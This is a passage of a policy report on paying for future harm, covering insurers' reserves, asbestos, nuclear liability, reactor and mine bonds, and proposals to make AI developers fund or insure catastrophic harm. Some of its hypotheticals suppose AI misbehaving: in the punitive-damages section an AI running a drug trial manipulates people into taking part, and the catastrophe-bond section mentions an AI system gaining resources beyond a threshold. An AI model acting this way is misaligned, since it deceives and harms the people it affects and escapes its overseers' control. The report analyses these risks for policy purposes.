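Liability claims usually take longer to report and settle than property claims, so insurers wait longer to learn whether their estimates were right. In 2025, US insurers' losses on "other liability", a category that includes many claims against businesses, rose to 68.0% of premiums, the highest share in 21 years. S&P Global (2026) finds comparisons with the early 2000s alarming because insurers had to add large sums at that time to their reserves for earlier years, often for asbestos and pollution.

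### Asbestos and the limits of past patterns

Builders once used asbestos widely for fireproofing. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a lethal cancer that usually appears decades after a worker inhales them. An insurer that covered an asbestos manufacturer in 1955 could have waited many years for the first claim from that year's exposure. Until then, the chain ladder would have estimated the cost of those claims at zero, because it multiplies the claims reported so far.

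Asbestos claims led Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, to file for bankruptcy in 1982, and dozens of other companies followed. Many of these bankruptcies created trusts to pay victims, but the trusts often pay only a fraction of each claim's value.

Estimates of the insurers' share kept rising. In December 2012 AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, raised its estimate of their total asbestos losses by $10 billion, to $85 billion. It saw "no end to these losses", according to Claims Journal's *A.M. Best Raises U.S. Asbestos Losses Estimate to $85B* (2012). AM Best later raised the estimate another 18%, to $100 billion, because injury claims were not slowing down, according to Pinsent Masons' *US insurers' expected asbestos liability to increase, says agency*.

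Insurance Journal (2016) reported that insurers' asbestos reserves would run out within eight years at the current rate of payment unless insurers added to them. Insurers kept adding money as new losses appeared, and eight years later they still held $14.5 billion. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline*, published in December 2025, estimates that reserves for asbestos and pollution together will last about another eight years. In 2024, insurers' new asbestos losses rose by 37.3%, to $1.5 billion.

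S&P's figures differ somewhat from AM Best's. Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025) reports that S&P found $12.37 billion of reserves and a nearly 29% rise in losses. Both firms found that reserves fell in 2024 while new losses rose. The remaining shortfall may not be large, since AM Best has kept its $100 billion estimate and calculates that insurers have paid or reserved all but about $3 billion of it.

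To set accurate reserves, insurers had to predict both how much illness there would be and what lawyers and courts would do. Awards and settlements grew as lawyers concentrated on the sickest patients. An AI developer would have to make both kinds of prediction for any harm that takes years to appear.

### Why insurers cannot reserve for next year's hurricane

Insurers have long wanted to save for rare disasters in quiet years, but international standards don't let them record the savings as a liability. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 4 Insurance Contracts*, issued in 2004, prohibits provisions for possible claims under contracts that do not exist at the end of the reporting period. These include catastrophe provisions, for rare disasters, and equalisation provisions, which smooth results between good and bad years. IFRS 17, which replaced IFRS 4 for most insurers in 2023, has the same effect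 because insurers applying it measure only the contracts they have issued.

Suppose an insurer sells one-year hurricane policies that all end on 31 December. A hurricane strikes about once in twenty years and costs the insurer $200 million, so, ignoring interest and expenses, it charges its customers a total of $10 million a year for the risk. If no hurricane comes this year, the insurer owes nothing on 31 December. Next year's customers have not signed yet, and they will pay for their own cover. A $10 million liability would have no creditor, so the standards treat the money as profit, which belongs to the owners.

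If the policies ran until June instead, the insurer would have to include the chance of a hurricane before June, because it has already promised to pay for one. So the standards allow for events that have not happened if an existing contract covers them. An AI developer could not rely on this, since it has no contract with the strangers its model might injure.

The case for catastrophe reserves is that the profit an insurer reports in quiet years is misleading. Over an average twenty years the insurer breaks even, but it reports a profit of $10 million in each of nineteen years and a loss of $190 million in the year of the hurricane. By then, it may have paid out the earlier profits in taxes and dividends. If the insurer could deduct $10 million from its profit every year and put it in a reserve, it would report no profit in the quiet years and have $200 million in the reserve by the twentieth.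 Spain's fund for bank losses worked in much the same way.

Opponents can answer that such a reserve hides how risky the business is, and that managers could use it to smooth profits, as the SEC suspected SunTrust of doing. The reserve will also be too small if the hurricane comes early. If it comes in the third year, the insurer has saved only $30 million towards a bill of $200 million.

Insurance supervisors can get much of the benefit of a reserve by requiring insurers to keep more capital, so the accounting ban on such reserves does less harm to insurers than it otherwise would. AI developers have no such supervisor, so nothing comparable stops them from spending the money if they count it as profit.

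### The Price-Anderson Act, 1957

Nuclear power needed an arrangement that would work even if the first accident came early. In the 1950s the industry's supporters argued that companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that owners of commercial reactors accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they pay.

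The money for one accident comes from three sources:

| Source | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Insurance for the site where the accident happened | $0.5 billion |
| $158.0 million for each of 95 reactors in the scheme | $15.0 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | $0.75 billion |
| **Total** | **about $16.3 billion** |

Only the $500 million of insurance is in place before an accident. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides it, and the limit applies to all claims over the site's lifetime. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average 2025 premium of about $1.5 million per site. At that price, the insurers would break even if each site used up its policy about once every 333 years, ignoring smaller claims and the insurers' costs.

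Reactor owners would pay the other $15.8 billion after an accident rather than hold it in advance, and only to the extent that the damage exceeds the site's insurance. The law limits these payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so victims could wait more than six years for the full amount. But reactor owners do not have to save up over decades, as they would for a catastrophe reserve, and the other owners still have to pay if the company that had the accident goes bankrupt. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes a version of the nuclear model for AI developers.

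The scheme's largest test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes and paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. In all, they spent about $71 million on claims and litigation, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. No American accident has used up a site's insurance, so the owners' promise to share the cost has never been tested.

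A much worse accident could exceed the cap. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan has passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The cap for a similar accident involving three reactors at one American site would be $47.8 billion. Congress would decide whether to pay more, and the act does not specify a source for the money.

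Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners pay nothing for damage above it. Supporters reply that the act gives victims a more certain and perhaps faster source of money than ordinary lawsuits. Both are right. Removing the cap would not by itself produce another $40 billion for victims, because a bankrupt utility could not pay it, but it might make owners more careful, up to the value of what they have to lose.

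### Trusts for closing reactors

Every reactor eventually closes and leaves radioactive material that someone must remove, whereas an accident may never happen. The NRC has had financial requirements for this removal work since 1988. According to the agency's inspector general (NRC OIG), a plant's owner must arrange the funding before the plant starts operating. Options include a trust fund, which is a funded reserve, and a guarantee from the owner's parent company.

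The NRC sets a minimum decommissioning fund for each type of reactor and requires owners to adjust it every year for changes in the cost of labour, energy and waste burial. Owners may use an estimate for their own site if it is higher. They report on the funds at least every two years and must correct any shortfall by the next report. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings of the 2025 Decommissioning Funding* (2026) counted about $84 billion in trusts for the 94 operating reactors, with no shortfalls, and $11.5 billion for 23 closed ones. The minimum does not cover the full cost of closing a plant, but the NRC says it provides most of the money.

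A trust can hold less than the remaining cost and still satisfy the NRC, because the money earns returns before the owner spends it. The NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report Table 2* lists $633 million in the trust for Unit 1 at Three Mile Island at the end of 2024, against an estimated remaining cost of $892 million. The NRC lets the owners of closed reactors assume returns of up to 2% a year above inflation. At 2%, with no withdrawals, $633 million would grow to $892 million in a little over 17 years, and the work is scheduled to end in 2081.

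Some reactor owners still rely on guarantees for part of their clean-up costs instead of setting aside the full amount. The fund for Fermi 1, a closed reactor in Michigan, held $3.1 million against a remaining cost of $27.5 million. A $35 million guarantee from DTE Energy covers the gap, so the clean-up depends partly on that company staying solvent. Even when money is set aside, someone has to check how owners spend it. A 2025 review published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that the commission could improve its monitoring of this spending.

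It is easier to estimate how much money these trusts need than it would be for an AI reserve. The reactor already exists and is contaminated, its closure is certain, and engineers can estimate what decommissioning will cost.

### Mine bonds and the bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

Congress took a similar approach to coal mines in 1977. A company must restore the land it mines, and it has to give the regulator, usually a state agency, a financial guarantee called a bond. The regulator sets the amount by estimating what it would cost to finish the work if the company did not. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes three main types:

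- With a surety bond, the mining company pays another company to guarantee the work.
- With a collateral bond, it gives the regulator cash, securities or a claim on other assets.
- With a self-bond, it promises to pay and hands over nothing.

In 2017 regulators held bonds worth about $10.2 billion, of which 76% were surety bonds. Collateral bonds and self-bonds made up 12% each.

Even when regulators could collect the bond money, it did not always cover the cost of restoring the land. From July 2007 to June 2016, companies forfeited more than 450 bonds because they had not done this work. Excluding states' shared bond pools, the money was enough in about 52% of cases and too little in 22%. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough.

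One reason for the shortfalls is that regulators may not approve a mine if they expect it to cause long-term water pollution. The initial bond therefore includes nothing for treating such pollution. If it happens anyway, the regulator has to ask the company for more money, perhaps when the mine is nearly exhausted, and such late requests often fail. In 2014, for example, Utah's regulator wanted another $195,000 from a company that had stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The company never provided it, although an official expected the $445,000 already posted to be enough.

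Self-bonds had a more basic weakness, because they depended on the same company whose failure they were supposed to cover. A company with a history of solvency could qualify with a net worth of $10 million, and its self-bonds could not exceed 25% of its net worth. But state regulators did not always know how much a company had self-bonded in other states. A company worth $1 billion could self-bond $200 million in each of three states, and each state's regulators might think the company was within its $250 million limit. Regulators also relied on past accounts, which could miss a recent decline in a company's finances.

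Between August 2015 and April 2016, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy filed for bankruptcy. GAO values their self-bonds at about $2 billion. *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, by the campaign group WORC, gives $2.3 billion, and Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines' Self-Bonding* (2016) gives roughly $3.6 billion, based on securities filings. "There is no money behind that promise," Joe Pizarchik, then head of the federal mining regulator, said of self-bonding in a video quoted by Insurance Journal (2016).

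In 2015 Wyoming decided that one mining company no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The company went bankrupt before doing so. Wyoming could have stopped it from mining, but that would have cut off income that might pay for the clean-up. The state instead let it continue without a valid bond and accepted a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of the bond's value, in case the company closed for good. The company replaced the bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement.

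All three companies reorganized instead of closing. The Interior Department said in October 2017 that the companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so the public largely avoided having to pay. If the companies had closed, the self-bonds would have been worth little. In 2018 GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds for coal. The federal Bureau of Land Management had already ended them in 2001 for mines producing metals such as gold and copper.

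Better bonds would not solve every problem with restoring mines. ABC News' *Hundreds of mines sit abandoned as overseeing agency faces staff shortages* (2026) reports that hundreds of abandoned coal mines remain unrestored while the agency that oversees them is short of staff.

### Who holds the money when a company fails

The four industries differ in who makes the estimate and in how far the money depends on the company that caused the harm.

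| | Who sets the amount | Who holds the money | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' claims reserves | The insurer and its actuaries | The insurer | Policyholders rank ahead of most creditors, and US state funds pay many claims up to a limit |
| Asbestos manufacturers | The manufacturer | The manufacturer, apart from any insurance | Victims share what is left, often through a trust |
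| Nuclear accidents | Congress and the insurance market | Insurers hold the first $500 million; reactor owners pay the rest afterwards | Insurers and the other owners still pay |
| Closing reactors | The NRC's formula or a site estimate | Usually a trust | Money in the trust remains set aside for the clean-up |
| Mines with surety or collateral bonds | The regulator | A surety company or the regulator | The regulator collects, but the bond may be too small |
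| Mines with self-bonds | The regulator | Nobody outside the company | The regulator has to seek payment in bankruptcy court |

An independent holder protects the money but does not ensure that the estimate is correct. Surety companies and regulators held real guarantees for many of the mines whose bonds fell short. An outside holder is not completely safe either, since GAO found that regulators sometimes struggled to judge whether surety companies were financially sound.

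Congress decided how to fund compensation for rare, very large nuclear accidents almost entirely without estimating the expected harm. The law requires reactor owners to carry as much insurance as the market will sell for each site, and adds a fixed contribution from every large reactor. Owners do not have to calculate the probability of a meltdown and reserve that fraction of the damage. Lawmakers could set up a fund for AI accidents in the same way, but its size would reflect what insurers and developers could pay and would be a poor measure of how dangerous the systems were.

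## Proposals since 2019 to make AI developers pay for future harm in advance

Lawyers, economists and safety researchers have proposed ways to make AI developers pay for harm before it happens, or at least to settle in advance who will pay. The proposals rely on compulsory contributions, insurance, bonds, damages and capital requirements, and none would change the accounting rules. Most of them deal with rare catastrophes, the kind of harm that an expected-loss reserve covers worst.

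### A fund for harm that nobody could foresee

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020), first circulated in 2019, is the earliest of these proposals and the closest to a funded reserve. It addresses a gap in the law. Courts generally hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and some AI failures are hard to foresee. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers deliberately trained an image classifier on wolves photographed in snow and huskies photographed without snow. The classifier learned to look for snow, so it labeled huskies in snow as wolves. If a hidden flaw like that injures someone, the victim may be unable to sue anyone successfully.

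Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a guarantee scheme modeled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies would probably have to join. They would pay in before any accident, and riskier companies would pay more. Someone harmed by AI would file a claim with the scheme and would give up the right to sue if they accepted its award. The scheme would also cover cases where suing is too expensive or complicated. Erdélyi and Erdélyi do not set an amount but suggest basing contributions on the damages victims could have won in court.

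Collecting the money after an accident would strain companies when they were already in difficulty. Collecting it in advance may make them pay more than the fund needs, because nobody knows how large it should be. They may also take less care once a fund exists to pay for their mistakes.

Unlike an ordinary reserve, this scheme would pay for harm that developers are not legally liable for. Its weak point is pricing, since charging riskier companies more would require forecasting harm that the scheme covers precisely because nobody foresaw it. The scheme's past claims could be used to forecast small, frequent accidents, but there would be no past claims for a new kind of catastrophe. Erdélyi and Erdélyi did not plan for one, because they thought a crisis that emptied the fund was "a highly remote possibility".

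### Capped liability with compulsory insurance

By 2024 catastrophes had become the main concern. Trout proposed special rules for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable up to a legal cap, and victims could sue nobody else. Developers would have to insure this liability and pay premiums every year, and the insurers would pay victims after an occurrence.

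The cap is meant to keep premiums affordable. Trout argues that it would reduce safety only slightly, because a developer already can't pay damages beyond what its assets are worth. Raising the cap far above $200 billion would probably make developers do less business without making them more careful. Compulsory insurance would also help with what economists call the winner's curse. The developers that pull ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, and a premium makes them pay according to someone else's estimate of it.

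In December 2025 Trout compared two ways to require AI developers to carry insurance. A broad rule might make many companies carry about $100 million of cover for all kinds of AI accidents. Trout expects this to achieve little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could and otherwise spend little on studying them. Trout prefers a narrow rule that makes a few leading developers carry $2 billion or more of cover for catastrophes named in the law.

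Insurers do not sell that much cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer up to a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. A $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Developers could respond by forming a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, and lending it their engineers. If they did not, lawmakers could force insurance companies to form a pool.

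Trout would not let developers meet the requirement with their own money. Many large companies own a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout argues that allowing captives, or letting developers "simply hold a minimum amount of financial assets", would give up an enormous part of the benefit. This is a serious objection to reserves, because a reserve, like a captive, leaves the developer to judge its own risk. An outside insurer can inspect the developer, set conditions and refuse cover, and it loses money if it sets the price too low. But the objection is mainly about preventing accidents, since a captive or a trust can still pay victims if the law keeps its money away from other creditors.

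### Whether insurers would make developers more careful

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could do much to prevent accidents, based on the history of cyber insurance. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers knew little about how often attacks happened or what they cost. Attackers also changed their methods, and a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers judged each customer's security from long questionnaires that missed technical details. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less for its insurance.

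Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be harder still. Experts disagree about which safeguards work, and a flaw in one popular model could affect many policyholders at once. Insurers might then help developers avoid lawsuits rather than prevent accidents. Cyber insurers did this by bringing in lawyers early, to keep the findings of investigations out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report risks and incidents, which would also give insurers better data.

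Trout agrees that insurers will struggle to price each developer's risk but thinks they can still be useful. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that lacks a particular safeguard, even if it cannot say what the safeguard is worth. A premium based on size rises as a developer deploys more widely, which matters if competition is pushing developers to deploy too fast. Trout also points out that cyber insurers' combined losses came to only 32.4% of premiums in 2017, the year of the large WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. Trout attributes the later jump in losses to the pandemic, which insurers had not thought to include in their prices.

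These accounts are compatible. Cyber insurers have mostly charged enough across the whole market, but they have been poor at telling careful customers from careless ones. Trout concedes that market-wide figures provide little information about how insurers price individual companies. A premium based on revenue gives a developer a reason to grow more slowly but hardly any reason to make its models safer, and a compulsory reserve based on revenue would have the same weakness.

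### Charging for near misses

Some catastrophes are too large for any insurer to cover, and the worst would leave no courts to award damages. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. He gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and, unable to recruit enough volunteers honestly, manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. A system capable of this could have done far more damage in other circumstances, so the court would award punitive damages for the uninsurable risk on top of the victims' ordinary compensation.

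The method depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion:

- With 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, each has to cost the developer $1 trillion ÷ 1,000 = $1 billion in punitive damages.
- With 10 near misses per catastrophe, each has to cost $1 trillion ÷ 10 = $100 billion.

Many large developers could pay or insure $1 billion, but hardly any could pay $100 billion. Weil recognizes this limit and suggests that governments may need to approve models before release if near misses turn out to be rare.

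A developer could also try to prevent near misses without reducing the underlying danger. The formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* partly guards against this. If near misses become rarer while the uninsurable risk stays the same, the punitive damages for each one rise, so the developer's expected total does not fall. This fails if the developer eliminates near misses altogether. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that liability could give companies strong incentives to do this without much reducing the risk of catastrophe.

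In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout adds that courts have never used punitive damages in this way and that the US Constitution's Due Process Clause may forbid it. Trout also thinks that damages for a related but smaller accident would give developers a vague and unreliable signal about what to fix. Trout proposes instead that the government insure the uninsurable risks and charge developers premiums based on the risk each one poses. The premium for human extinction would be a tax, because nobody would be left to file a claim, and the government could spend it on safety.

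Weil rejects the kind of liability cap that Trout took from nuclear law. He thinks a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes. Weil has since put more weight on insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in February in which he would also argue for insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

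### Making competitors pay the rest

Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that if a developer cannot pay for all the damage from a catastrophe it causes, the other developers of the most advanced models should pay the rest. Each would pay in proportion to its risk, as estimated by a formula that might include computing power, model size and AI revenue. For example, if a developer that can pay $20 billion causes $50 billion of damage, the others would owe the remaining $30 billion, and a developer with a fifth of their combined risk would owe $6 billion.

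Friedman hopes that developers would then watch one another and share safety research, since each would lose money when the others made mistakes. Normally the competitors would pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money, so that developer could not take risks at their expense. But Friedman would consider making them pay earlier in some cases, because a bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or leave the developer's technology with less scrupulous owners.

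Like the nuclear accident scheme, this plan doesn't require anyone to set money aside, so there is no risk of a catastrophe coming before a fund is full. But an accident that bankrupted one leading developer would probably frighten investors away from the others just when they owed $30 billion. The nuclear scheme also spreads its payments over 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. Friedman acknowledges a different limit, which is that competitors have little to fear if courts rarely hold the first developer liable.

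### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), published in January, proposes getting the money from investors before anything goes wrong. A catastrophe bond, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes, works as follows:

1. Investors pay money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets.
2. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon.
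3. If a catastrophe defined in the contract happens, the entity releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
4. If none happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

The contract could define the catastrophe by a court award, which is accurate but slow. Using a measurable event instead, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some threshold, would pay faster, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. A trigger based on losses across the whole industry would avoid arguments about who was responsible, but would weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. To restore some of that incentive, AI Frontiers would tie each developer's coupon to an independent safety index.

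The cost estimate assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year. Because the risk is new and hard to model, they would want four to six times that amount on top:

- Lower coupon: 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%
- Higher coupon: 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support this much cover:

- At 14%: $50 million ÷ 0.14 = $357 million
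- At 10%: $50 million ÷ 0.10 = $500 million

AI Frontiers estimates that $50 million would buy $350 million to $500 million of cover. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because bond investors usually count the expected loss as part of the multiple. On that basis, the coupon would be 8% to 12%, and $50 million would buy about $417 million to $625 million.

Suppose the 2% is a one-in-fifty chance each year of losing the whole $500 million. The expected annual loss is then $10 million, so a reserve funded for one year holds $10 million, while the bond makes $500 million available. But the developers pay $50 million a year for the bond, five times the expected loss, and they do not get that money back in years without a loss.

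Even $500 million is small compared with the catastrophes these proposals are meant to cover. Friedman mentions Hurricane Katrina, which caused about $125 billion of damage, or 250 times as much. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Investors may hesitate to buy the bonds because an AI catastrophe would probably also push down technology shares, whereas a hurricane usually has little effect on the stock market. The 2% is also an estimate, with no loss record behind it. AI Frontiers says that if the bonds did not sell, the risk may be higher than developers or regulators had assumed, but it could also mean that investors did not know how to judge the risk.

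| Proposal | Who pays | When | How much | What triggers payment to victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee scheme (Erdélyi and Erdélyi) | AI companies | Before the harm | Not set; riskier companies pay more | Harm that victims cannot recover in court |
| Compulsory insurance (Trout) | Leading developers, through premiums | Before | Cover of $2 billion or more each | A catastrophe named in the law |
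| Punitive damages (Weil) | The responsible developer | After a near miss | A court's estimate of the uninsurable risk | A smaller harm that could have been far worse |
| Shared liability (Friedman) | Competing developers | After | Whatever the responsible developer cannot pay | Normally, that developer running out of money |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | Developers pay coupons; investors bear the loss | Before | $350 million to $500 million at first | A court award, a measured event or industry-wide losses |

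### Bank capital rules for AI developers

The proposals nearest to this subject copy the rules for banks. A former bank trader has suggested that AI developers hold capital equal to a percentage of their revenue from tokens, the units of text that models process and developers charge for. The percentage would depend on how powerful the model was and how well outsiders could check it:

| Type of model | Share of token revenue | On $10 billion of revenue |
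|---|---|---|
| Narrow system with mostly provable outputs | 1–3% | $100–300 million |
| General model that has passed outside testing | 5–10% | $0.5–1 billion |
| Powerful model whose reasoning nobody can verify | 20–35% or more | $2–3.5 billion or more |

A developer in the bottom row could move up a row and free at least $1 billion in capital by making its model easy enough to check. Shareholders would also have a reason to care about safety, because money held as capital cannot pay for new data centers. The trader argues that a rule is needed because competition stops developers from holding such money voluntarily. A developer that did so would report a lower return to its owners than its competitors.

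The percentages are illustrative and not based on any estimate of harm. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger, because a developer that gave away a dangerous model would earn no token revenue from it and would not have to hold anything. It is also unclear what the developer would hold. Capital need not be cash, so a developer could meet a capital rule with computer chips that lose most of their value in a crisis. A rule requiring cash that the developer could not touch would create a funded reserve, but the reserve would be sized for a much worse year than average, and victims would still have to win in court to get any of it.

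Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, follows the bank rules more closely but leaves out the money. The paper, presented at a machine-learning conference in July, takes its structure from Basel III, the international capital standards written after the 2008 crisis. It covers models that developers use inside their own companies, because these are often the most capable and the least regulated. Three measures take the place of a bank's risk figures:

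- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* is the computing power used to train the model, multiplied by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach.
- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model fail. Independent testers with deep access count for more.
- The *Alignment Robustness Score* measures how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

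A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations, with an autonomy score of 0.5 and a reach of 0.2, has a compute-at-risk of 10²⁶ × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10²⁵. If the developer connects the model to twice as many systems, its reach rises to 0.4 and its compute-at-risk doubles. Mehta provisionally counts an hour of testing with full access to the model's internals as one hour, and an hour through the ordinary public interface as 0.2. An outside team that spends 1,000 hours prompting the model through the public interface therefore adds only 200 hours.

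Under Mehta's proposal, a high compute-at-risk or a low robustness score requires a larger "buffer" of more testing, more independent audits, less access to tools and networks, and slower deployment. The requirements tighten when capabilities advance quickly across the industry and loosen when progress slows, much as banks must build extra capital during a credit boom. Mehta's buffer is meant to prevent losses rather than absorb them afterward as a bank's does, so it would cost developers money without producing any for victims.

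Mehta expects developers to game the measures, as banks gamed theirs by choosing favorable assumptions. Bank regulators responded by barring banks from using their own models to reduce their risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach for the same purpose. Developers might also rush to pass a milestone before the rules tightened, or hide that they had passed it. Mehta tries to prevent this with gradual increases, audits and penalties for false reports.

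Other differences from banking are harder to fix. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but "AI capital" has no equivalent accounts. AI capabilities change within weeks or months, which leaves supervisors little time to think, and central bank lending cannot stop a misaligned system from spreading across the world. Mehta admits that ratios and tiers might therefore give false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises first.

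Another flaw in the compute measure is that it scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system yet built. If every developer's systems became twice as autonomous, the leader would still score 1, and the measure would stay the same unless training compute also rose.

### Whether AI harm has an equivalent of capital

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) adapt the bank formula for expected loss to cover harm from AI agents. They argue that no equivalent of capital exists for agents, and give three reasons why a buffer of money cannot do for agents what capital does for banks. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but wrote in a personal capacity.

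An AI agent might leak a customer's records, send money to the wrong account and break a regulation in the same session, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to convert these harms into a common unit. The lack of a common unit is a good reason not to reduce all harm to one number, but it matters less for a reserve, which covers only what the developer expects to pay. Courts put a price on injuries and leaks whenever they award damages. A judge or jury, not the developer, makes the value judgment this involves.

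Their next reason is that protections against AI harm are not interchangeable. A dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, but spare human reviewers can't reverse a payment, and an off-switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. This objection applies to buffers like Mehta's to the extent that they let developers make up for a fragile model with more testing, but not to money held to pay damages, since the same dollar can compensate for a leak or a physical injury.

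Finally, a reserve cannot undo irreversible harm, such as the theft of data. Nagaraj and Lee prove that if reviewers cannot catch an irreversible action in time, no amount of spending on detection or repair will bring the worst cases within an acceptable limit. Only preventing the action will, for example by never giving the agent the ability to take it. The proof depends on that assumption about reviewers, which is plausible for an agent that acts within seconds.

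A reserve cannot undo irreversible harm, so it cannot replace prevention. But money is still useful after such harm. Liability insurers, for example, pay the families of people who die in accidents. Irreversibility is a decisive argument against reserves only for catastrophes so large that nobody could pay, or nobody would be left to receive the money.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that expected harm is "budgetable", like the losses for which banks make provisions. They object to holding money against rare, extreme harm, which does not rule out a reserve for ordinary harm.

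Nagaraj and Lee also find a more serious problem for reserves, which is that one flaw in a model can cause accidents at many businesses at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses use agents built on one model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident this year. If the accidents are independent, about ten businesses will have one, and a reserve for ten accidents will roughly cover the cost. If a single flaw causes all the accidents, there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance that all 1,000 businesses have one. The expected number is still ten, so the reserve is the same size, but it will either go unused or cover only 1% of the damage. Adding more customers does not help. They conclude that society should limit its dependence on any single model beforehand.

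### The liability laws behind the proposals

Apart from the Erdélyis' fund and Mehta's buffers, these proposals mostly depend on courts or lawmakers making developers liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will make European law stricter for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers must pay for death, injury, and certain damage to property and data caused by a defect, even if they were not negligent. When technical complexity makes a defect or its effects too hard to prove, a court can presume them. The directive still does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a company whose AI agent placed a ruinous order.

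The directive does not require manufacturers to hold insurance or reserves, but it allows member states to set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. A government could use that permission to create a fund like the Erdélyis'.

In the United States, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* is a model bill that the institute, an AI safety campaign group, published for state legislatures in July 2026. It would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable if a model caused any of the following:

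- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months.

If several developers contributed to a model, such as one company that built it and another that trained it further, victims could recover the full amount from any of them. The developers would settle their shares afterwards. A developer that released a model's weights, the files anyone needs to run and modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Developers could not use contracts to pass the cost to their customers. Businesses that only used the model would not be liable under the act.

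The bill does not require developers to buy insurance, post a bond or hold a reserve. It would greatly increase what a developer owed after a catastrophe without ensuring that the developer could pay, so start-ups would remain judgment-proof. The bill would affect the largest technology companies more, because they have much more to lose.

Other American legislation relies less on liability. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but limits penalties to $1 million even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The limit does not apply to damages victims might win in an ordinary lawsuit. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability itself. A developer protected by such a law could accurately record a smaller reserve for the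 same expected harm.

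## What AI developers record and insure in 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers have not yet enacted the proposals for funds, bonds and compulsory insurance, so AI developers still account for harm like any other company facing lawsuits. They record a loss after the harm has happened, and usually after someone has sued. SpaceX and Anthropic both filed for public share sales in 2026, so outsiders can now see some of the amounts.

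### How a US company records a lawsuit

FASB has renumbered its 1975 standard as ASC 450 but kept the two conditions for an accrual. What a company does about a claim depends on how likely it is to lose:

- If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company records an accrual.
- If a loss is reasonably possible, meaning more than remote but less than likely, the company describes the claim in the notes to its accounts. It also estimates the possible loss or states that it cannot.
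- If the chance of a loss is remote, the company generally need not mention the claim.

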